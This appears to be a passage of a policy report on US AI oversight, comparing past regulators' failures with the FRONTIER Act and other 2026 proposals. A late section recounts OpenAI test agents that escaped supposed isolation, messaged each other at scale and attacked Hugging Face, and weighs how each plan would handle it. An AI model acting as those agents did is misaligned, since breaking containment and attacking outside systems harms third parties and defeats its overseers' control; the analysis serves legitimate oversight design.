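In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts advised that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC. Five years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

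By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission that October. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the NRC took over regulation in January 1975, while a separate research agency took over development and later became part of the Energy Department.

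The split removed the worst conflict of interest but did not end the temptation to favor plant owners. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by the end of the year for an inspection, then let the owner wait until February. After the shutdown, workers found a hole in the reactor lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

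The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a different conflict because it both regulated the safety of offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it. According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the Interior Department set up the agency by a secretary's order in 1982 to fix poor royalty collection. Its staff had an incentive to favor drilling even without instructions to do so, since more wells meant more money to collect.

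On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill of about 4.9 million barrels, the largest in American history. The crew had misread a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. MMS had no rule requiring that test and no detailed requirements for testing the cement that keeps a well stable, according to the national commission's text, reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The commission wrote that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

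The Interior Department's inspector general had also found that staff in the Gulf region accepted sports tickets and meals from oil companies, and that one inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. The commission put part of the blame outside MMS. It wrote that companies had "regularly and intensely resisted" stronger oversight, according to Grossman (2011), and that members of Congress and several administrations had failed to support it. MMS lacked the money and engineers to keep up as drilling moved into deeper water.

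ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's main recommendation was a safety agency completely separate from leasing. The Interior Department had already begun dividing MMS, and it eventually gave safety, leasing and revenue to three different offices.

An AI bill could repeat either mistake. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists largely to promote American business, so a regulator placed there would report to a department with the same conflict the AEC had. A fee based on AI revenue could recreate the incentive MMS had, unless the statute fixes the agency's total budget so that the agency gains nothing when developers sell more.

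### What each check can catch

No single check would have caught all of these failures. The times below are rough.

| Check | What it catches | Time | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Rules and orders that exceed the statute, lack evidence or skip a step | About two months for a stay, up to two years for a ruling | Months of extra drafting; a stay suspends the measure |
| Jury trial | Penalties the agency can't justify to outsiders | About three years | Slower penalties; none for stop orders |
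| Congressional Review Act | New rules that Congress and the President both dislike | A few months | A two-month wait for major rules |
| Inspector general | Misconduct, pressure and broken internal policy | About a year | Staff time |
| GAO audit | Poor management and missed duties | Often a year or more | Staff time |
| Sunset clause | Powers that Congress would no longer grant | Five to ten years | None at first; the agency may lose the power entirely |

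**Judicial review** deals well with overreach but is poor at catching the other two failures. A company can generally challenge only an agency's final decision, not a hint, and judges rarely review an agency's choice to leave a company alone. The Detroit reactor case shows how far judges may defer to an agency on safety, even when it has overruled its own experts.

The Constitution offers some protection against informal pressure from regulators. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. But the ruling came six years after the group sued, and its argument works only when officials use pressure to punish speech.

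**Jury trials** became more important in June 2024 with *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own administrative law judge, and the commissioners then fined him and his firm $300,000. Six Supreme Court justices ruled that Jarkesy had a right to a jury in federal court. They reasoned that the SEC's charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim, and that courts of law have traditionally imposed fines meant to punish.

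In-house trials are not always quick. The SEC took seven years to get from its complaint against Jarkesy to a final order. The Supreme Court also left in place a 1977 decision that let OSHA fine employers without a jury for breaking safety rules that did not exist in common law. An AI agency could therefore perhaps fine a developer in-house for failing to file a test report, but probably not for lying to customers about the results. A drafter can avoid the question of which fines need a jury by making the agency sue in federal court for every penalty. The agency would keep its power to order a model offline, since such an order is not a fine, and so would lose little time in an emergency.

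**The Congressional Review Act** of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency's new rule by a simple majority in each house, with no filibuster in the Senate. The President must sign the resolution, or Congress must override his veto. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so most cancellations have come soon after the White House changed parties. An earlier law, passed in 1980, let the two houses veto an FTC rule without the President. Congress used that power in 1982 against a rule on used cars, but the courts struck down the veto because Congress can't change the law without sending a bill to the President.

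The act can also apply to some guidance. In 2018 Congress canceled a five-year-old CFPB bulletin on car loans after GAO decided it counted as a rule. The act doesn't apply to an order against one company or an examiner's remark.

The Congressional Review Act's harshest effect is that once Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If Congress canceled an AI agency's new computing threshold, developers could argue for years about whether the next one was too similar. The AI statute should say that after a cancellation, the previous threshold takes effect again and the agency may propose a different number.

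**Inspectors general and GAO** can examine emails and phone calls that never reach a judge. The FDIC's inspector general issued its report on Operation Choke Point 11 months after members of Congress requested it. Its recommendations led the FDIC to promise clearer rules on pressuring banks, but the inspector general couldn't order any changes, and the three banks had stopped making refund loans more than three years earlier. According to an opening statement at a House Financial Services Committee hearing, a later inquiry into those loans produced a 180-page report, but the public got only a summary.

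Because GAO works for Congress and not the President, it is the safer choice for a regular audit of an AI agency. The statute should give GAO staff with security clearances access to the agency's tests, and should require an audit every two years rather than only after a scandal. GAO put federal oversight of oil and gas on its list of high-risk programs in February 2011, ten months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

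**Sunset clauses** end a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. They force members to reconsider a power they granted when they knew less, which suits AI. The danger is that Congress fails to vote. The main US export control law expired in 2001, and Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going. Congress didn't replace the law until 2018, with the act later used against Anthropic. The lapse gave companies no relief and left Congress with less say over the controls.

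A better model is the FDA's power to charge drug companies fees, which Congress has renewed every five years since 1992 while the agency's safety powers stay in force. An AI bill could put expiry dates on a few unusual powers, such as acting against risks the statute doesn't list, and make the testing rules and examinations permanent. Industries that want a weaker agency would still ask for one at each renewal, as they did in 1980.

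### Documents an outsider should be able to get

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies have 20 working days to answer, but many take months, and they may withhold trade secrets and classified information. Another exemption covers bank examinations, so the public saw the findings on Silicon Valley Bank only because the Fed published them after the bank failed. An AI regulator should publish the main documents without waiting for a request.

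It would have to remove model weights, training methods, working attack techniques and the questions in secret tests. It could delay details of an unfixed flaw for 90 days, and longer only if the inspector general agreed. GAO, the inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress would receive the full versions, so that someone outside the agency could check whether it was hiding embarrassment behind security. With those limits, an outsider should be able to get:

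- every order, waiver and exemption, with the reasons and a summary of the evidence, within seven days
- the log of informal requests to developers, published every quarter, with the power that each official relied on
- the results of the agency's tests on each released model, next to the standard it had to meet
- the number and age of serious findings that each developer has not fixed, and the agency's reasons for not issuing an order
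- any written advice from the agency's experts that its leaders rejected, with their explanation
- records of meetings with developers and of every change the White House requested to a rule or decision
- senior officials' previous employers, financial conflicts and next jobs

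## Testing the AI proposals against the precedents

The FRONTIER Act would make some of those documents public, including redacted reports from private assessors and the government's final emergency orders. It is the only one of the five main plans for overseeing frontier developers that members of Congress have introduced as a bill. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is a framework, and Sunstein proposed his commission in an essay. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation.

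### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. They developed it from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each size has all the duties of the one below it:

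- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
- A "large" developer (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending) must also register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) must also hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a Commerce license.

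The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The framework and safeguards pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The assessor must weigh the probability and size of the harm together, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count. That suits AI better than the new banking test, under which regulators generally consider whether harm is likely.

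Assessors could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. They would report at least every six months, to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. But the company would choose its assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The bill partly offsets this by letting Commerce order a second assessment to check the first.

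Several of the act's clauses would cause problems that older regulators have already had. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the computing threshold by rule, but not lower it. Dangerous models trained with computing power below the threshold would therefore fall outside the act, including its emergency powers, until Congress amended it. The clause also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of a list whose items are numbered. A judge could probably work out what Congress meant, but the FTC lost its non-compete rule partly because of where a clause appeared in its statute.

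The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after Commerce first licenses an assessor with capacity to take on a client. An administration that disliked the law could prevent the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. A fixed starting date would solve this. The CFPB's statute has a similar flaw, because the agency's funding depends on a request from its own director.

The bill also does little about the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners reported problems and managers didn't fix them. A very large developer would have 14 days to answer an assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on the answer. The company would risk a penalty for lying about its plans, but apparently not for openly declining the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it isn't clear whether Congress means action by developers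 or by assessors. Most penalties are capped at $1 million a day, which is under 2% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year.

The office would also have little funding of its own, because developers' fees would cover only the cost of the register and annual appropriations would have to pay for everything else. The bill doesn't let the office pay its specialists more than ordinary civil servants. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, though the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries. This may be an unintended result of the job's new title, because the earlier draft gave much the same job to the director of CAISI, a body the July bill does not mention.

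### Emergency orders under the bill

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the developer would have to receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow time for it. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

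The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to prove his case, but he or an official he chose would also decide it. He could then issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it by making new findings. A developer that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

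This would have improved on the June order against Anthropic's models in some ways. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to give the company his preliminary reasons and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. He could not have used export law instead if his reason was imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still use it for a different reason, such as concern about spying.

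But the public might have learned no more than it did. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order before the final one was issued. A provisional order that lasted only as long as the June order could therefore end without being published or challenged in court on other grounds.

### The outlines and essays

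Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Their plan resembles the FRONTIER Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, an outside check on the companies' work, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not name the agency in charge or specify who would choose the outside checker. Beyer is still asking experts for comments on the bill text.

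Sunstein wrote 16 short notes and called them tentative, so not every gap should count as a mistake. His five-member commission would write rules, investigate, demand regular reports, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. It might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, with a classified version if necessary, and consult the Secretaries of Defense and State in some cases. He is unsure whether it should license AI companies or models, or whether the industry should fund the commission. He does not discuss which companies it would cover or what would happen to state laws.

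Anthropic has asked for more over the course of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, keeps the testing and auditing of the company's June proposal but goes further:

| | June proposal and draft bill | Principles of November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must assess risk | Mainly around release | Before it trains a model or uses it internally |
| Evaluators | They review the company's test results | They work inside the company with "employee-like access" |
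| Pace of development | No limit | Possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor |
| Next generation of models | No general condition | Developers must meet safety thresholds before advancing |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the length of the wait and the condition for advancing. Amodei wants a wait because AI could improve faster than people can check the results if one model helps build a more capable model, which then builds another. He calls this full recursive self-improvement. The wait would give staff time to find a model's faults before it passed them on to the next one.

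Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Unless such evaluators could order corrections, as Hughes's government supervisors could, they would depend on someone else to act on what they saw.

Jayapal released her National AI Charter Act on October 1, and it is by far the strictest of the five proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies. Charters would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, and would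 need a union representative on the board.

She compares the charter to oversight of national banks, but Congress leaves the approval of individual banks to the OCC. When Congress chartered national banks itself, politics decided whether the charters were renewed. Congress let the First Bank of the United States close in 1811 after a tied vote in the Senate, and President Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832. Each large AI company would face a vote like that every ten years. The plan also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a cloud provider or a bank with its own models would need a charter.

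Two narrower bills fill some of the gaps. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very expensive AI system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Under that bill, the NSA would review a model for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, as drug companies could release a drug under the 1938 law.

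### The five plans compared

A dash in the table means the point is still open, except for the SAFE AI Act, Anthropic's plans and Jayapal's framework. For those, it means only that the announcement or news accounts don't settle the point, so the fuller documents are worth checking.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Sunstein | Anthropic and Amodei | Jayapal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill, under revision | Outline | Essay | Proposal, draft bill and essay | Framework |
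| Covered companies | Train models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger companies | Frontier developers; no threshold given | — | June: models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | "AI companies", undefined |
| Rulemaking | Ordinary notice and comment; first rules due in 180 days | — | Ordinary notice and comment | — | — |
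| Inside access | Licensed private assessors | "Outside set of eyes" | Investigations and required reports | Embedded evaluators | Inspectors; officials and nonprofits test systems in use |
| Release approval | No | — | Perhaps licensing | Government may block a release | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Emergency stop | Secretary of Commerce | Yes; official not named | Commission | Government may reverse a release | Federal safety inspectors |
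| Leadership | Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints | — | Five commissioners | — | New authority, with state attorneys general as advisers |
| Funding | Fees for the register only | — | Perhaps the industry | Companies may pay their evaluators | Charter fees |
| Review | Hearing in 30 days, then a federal court in Washington | "Due process", no details | Courts, "probably" for emergency orders | — | — |
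| State law | July: blocks new duties on disclosure, audits and incidents. November: stricter state laws survive | Stricter state laws survive | — | — | Stricter state laws survive |

The clearest agreement is on state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, but left them free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. On November 19, the day the SAFE outline came out, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text.

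A federal floor doesn't give technology companies the single national standard they wanted, because a developer might still have to satisfy a dozen different state audit laws. But if a federal agency became inactive under a hostile President, stricter state laws would remain in force. The July version would have removed that protection in the areas where it relied on Commerce.

### Where Congress stands

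By December 1, 2026, Congress had passed none of these plans. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In November, Trahan was still revising the text.

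Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and they are far from the two-thirds majorities in both houses that could override a veto by President Trump. An AI law will therefore probably need Republican votes and his signature.

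That favors plans like the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which have sponsors from both parties and, from what those sponsors have said, would not require approval before every release. Jayapal's plan would be very hard to pass before 2029. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

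Lieu has more influence than he did in July, because House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He wants his shutdown bill passed before the current Congress ends and is drafting another on testing and audits. Incoming committee leaders may slow progress. Some have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

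OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI told the public on July 21.

METR later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

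The table compares the real events with what the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have required if the Act had already been in force for several years and OpenAI had counted as a very large developer.

| Date | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 11 | OpenAI prepared the test | OpenAI has a framework that covers internal use and sends Commerce a risk summary every three months; an assessor reports every six. Nobody has to announce a particular test |
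| July 11–13 | The agents attacked | No report is due, because OpenAI doesn't know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Hugging Face can report it to the Under Secretary, who may read the report but doesn't have to |
| July 20 | OpenAI identified its agents | OpenAI has 72 hours to report |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | The Secretary can order a halt, if he hasn't already |
| July 23 | Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill | OpenAI's report is due |

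So the government might have received OpenAI's report as late as ten days after the attack ended, and possibly two days after newspapers reported it. The 72-hour limit is short, but it starts only when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. OpenAI also would not have had to notify Hugging Face. Congress could require developers to monitor dangerous tests as they happen, and could require the Under Secretary to read reports from victims.

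OpenAI might also have argued that it had nothing to report. The attack almost certainly did not cause harm on the scale specified in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and OpenAI described this evaluation as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The best remaining ground for requiring a report is "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. Most people would say OpenAI had lost control of agents that broke into another company, but a lawyer could argue that it had lost control only of the test environment.

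An order to stop would have required the Secretary to decide that the model presented an imminent risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. He could have argued that agents able to attack one company might attack a hospital network next. OpenAI could have replied that it had already contained the agents.

If he had issued a provisional order on July 21 and OpenAI had asked for a hearing the next day, he would have had until August 21 to decide. OpenAI could have gone to court only after a final order. Without one, the restriction would have ended by August 28. This timetable is slow for an AI developer, though quick by the standards of older regulators.

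The other plans leave more of the test unanswered. "Not specified" has the same meaning here as the dash in the earlier table.

| Plan | Before the attack | Who hears about it, and when | Who could order a halt | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Safety framework | Incident report; recipient and deadline not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sunstein | Depends on the commission's rules | Regular reports; no deadline for incidents specified | Commission | Probably the courts |
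| Anthropic's June proposal | Tests and an independent review | Not specified | Government, for a release; internal use not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's November principles | Risk assessment before internal use | Embedded evaluators, if they notice; report to government not specified | Government, for an unsafe model; halt to a test not specified | Not specified |
| Jayapal | Charter, and a working shutdown switch | Not specified | Federal safety inspectors | Not specified |
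| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown switch, but only for systems offered to customers | Nobody, because the attack began in a test | Nobody | Does not arise |

Even where a plan has no appeals clause, a company could usually challenge a final order in court under the APA.

The last row is the most surprising, because Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The testing exemption is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and nobody wants a federal report each time they succeed. The bill could keep the exemption and still cover any test that affects a computer outside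 the developer's control.

Embedded evaluators might have made the biggest difference. Someone with an employee's access could have seen tens of thousands of unexpected messages between agents within hours. But OpenAI's employees had that access too, and the company still took a week to identify its agents as the attackers. An evaluator would have needed an assignment to monitor tests, the tools to do it, and a government contact to alert.

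Amodei's waiting period would not have helped. It would delay the use of a model to build its successor, and developers would probably spend those weeks testing the model, as OpenAI was doing. A longer wait could therefore mean more tests like OpenAI's. These tests need their own safety rules, such as proof that agents can't reach the internet and an automatic shutdown if they do. The FAA's special certificates for prototypes are a precedent for such rules. After the attack, Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act. The July text requires large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, but not to show that a test environment is secure.

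### Judging a model's danger

Westover and Sheffield object that nobody can yet judge a model's danger case by case. If they are right, every plan that requires such judgments would be hard to carry out. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. Officials would have to decide whether a system is safe enough to release under Jayapal's plan, and whether it is dangerous enough to block under Amodei's.

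The objection is strong, but it applies less to rules about conduct. Nobody had to measure how dangerous OpenAI's agents were to see that a test environment should stop them from attacking another company. Duties to protect model weights, report incidents and tell the truth about test results don't depend on that measurement either. Such duties make up a large part of the FRONTIER Act, and an agency could enforce them from the start.

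Where a decision does need a ruling, Congress would again have to choose who bears the burden of proof. Jayapal puts it on the developer, while the American AI Security Act lets a release go ahead if the government's review is late.

Drug regulators also began without reliable methods. The FDA had existed for four decades before modern randomized trials became common. But new drugs arrived slowly, so the FDA had time to learn. An AI agency might still be working out how to test one generation of models after the next two have been released.

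Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, and Casar repeated the call after Amodei published his principles. A ban would avoid arguments about acceptable risk, but someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, and would need tests that Westover and Sheffield think nobody has.

### Anthropic as a sponsor

Bullock objects that Anthropic's lobbying has worked against its stated aims, and there is some evidence for this. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove a proposed new regulator from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The legislators made changes along those lines, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two years later, Anthropic was asking for the federal government to have the power to block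 unsafe models.

Anthropic can reply that its view changed as the models did. Amodei has argued that early rules might have locked in the wrong requirements. He also says that the company has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, though no law required it to. The delay is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, but outsiders can't tell how much it hurt the company, and Anthropic can end its voluntary commitments whenever it likes.

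Sponsors have to check where a company's interests might have shaped the details of its proposal, even though self-interest doesn't make a good proposal bad. A large developer can afford embedded evaluators and a 90-day wait more easily than a rival that is running out of money, and the wait would give whichever company was ahead more time to profit from its current model. In Anthropic's draft bill, the clause that lets companies pay their own evaluators deserves the most suspicion, given the results in Gujarat.
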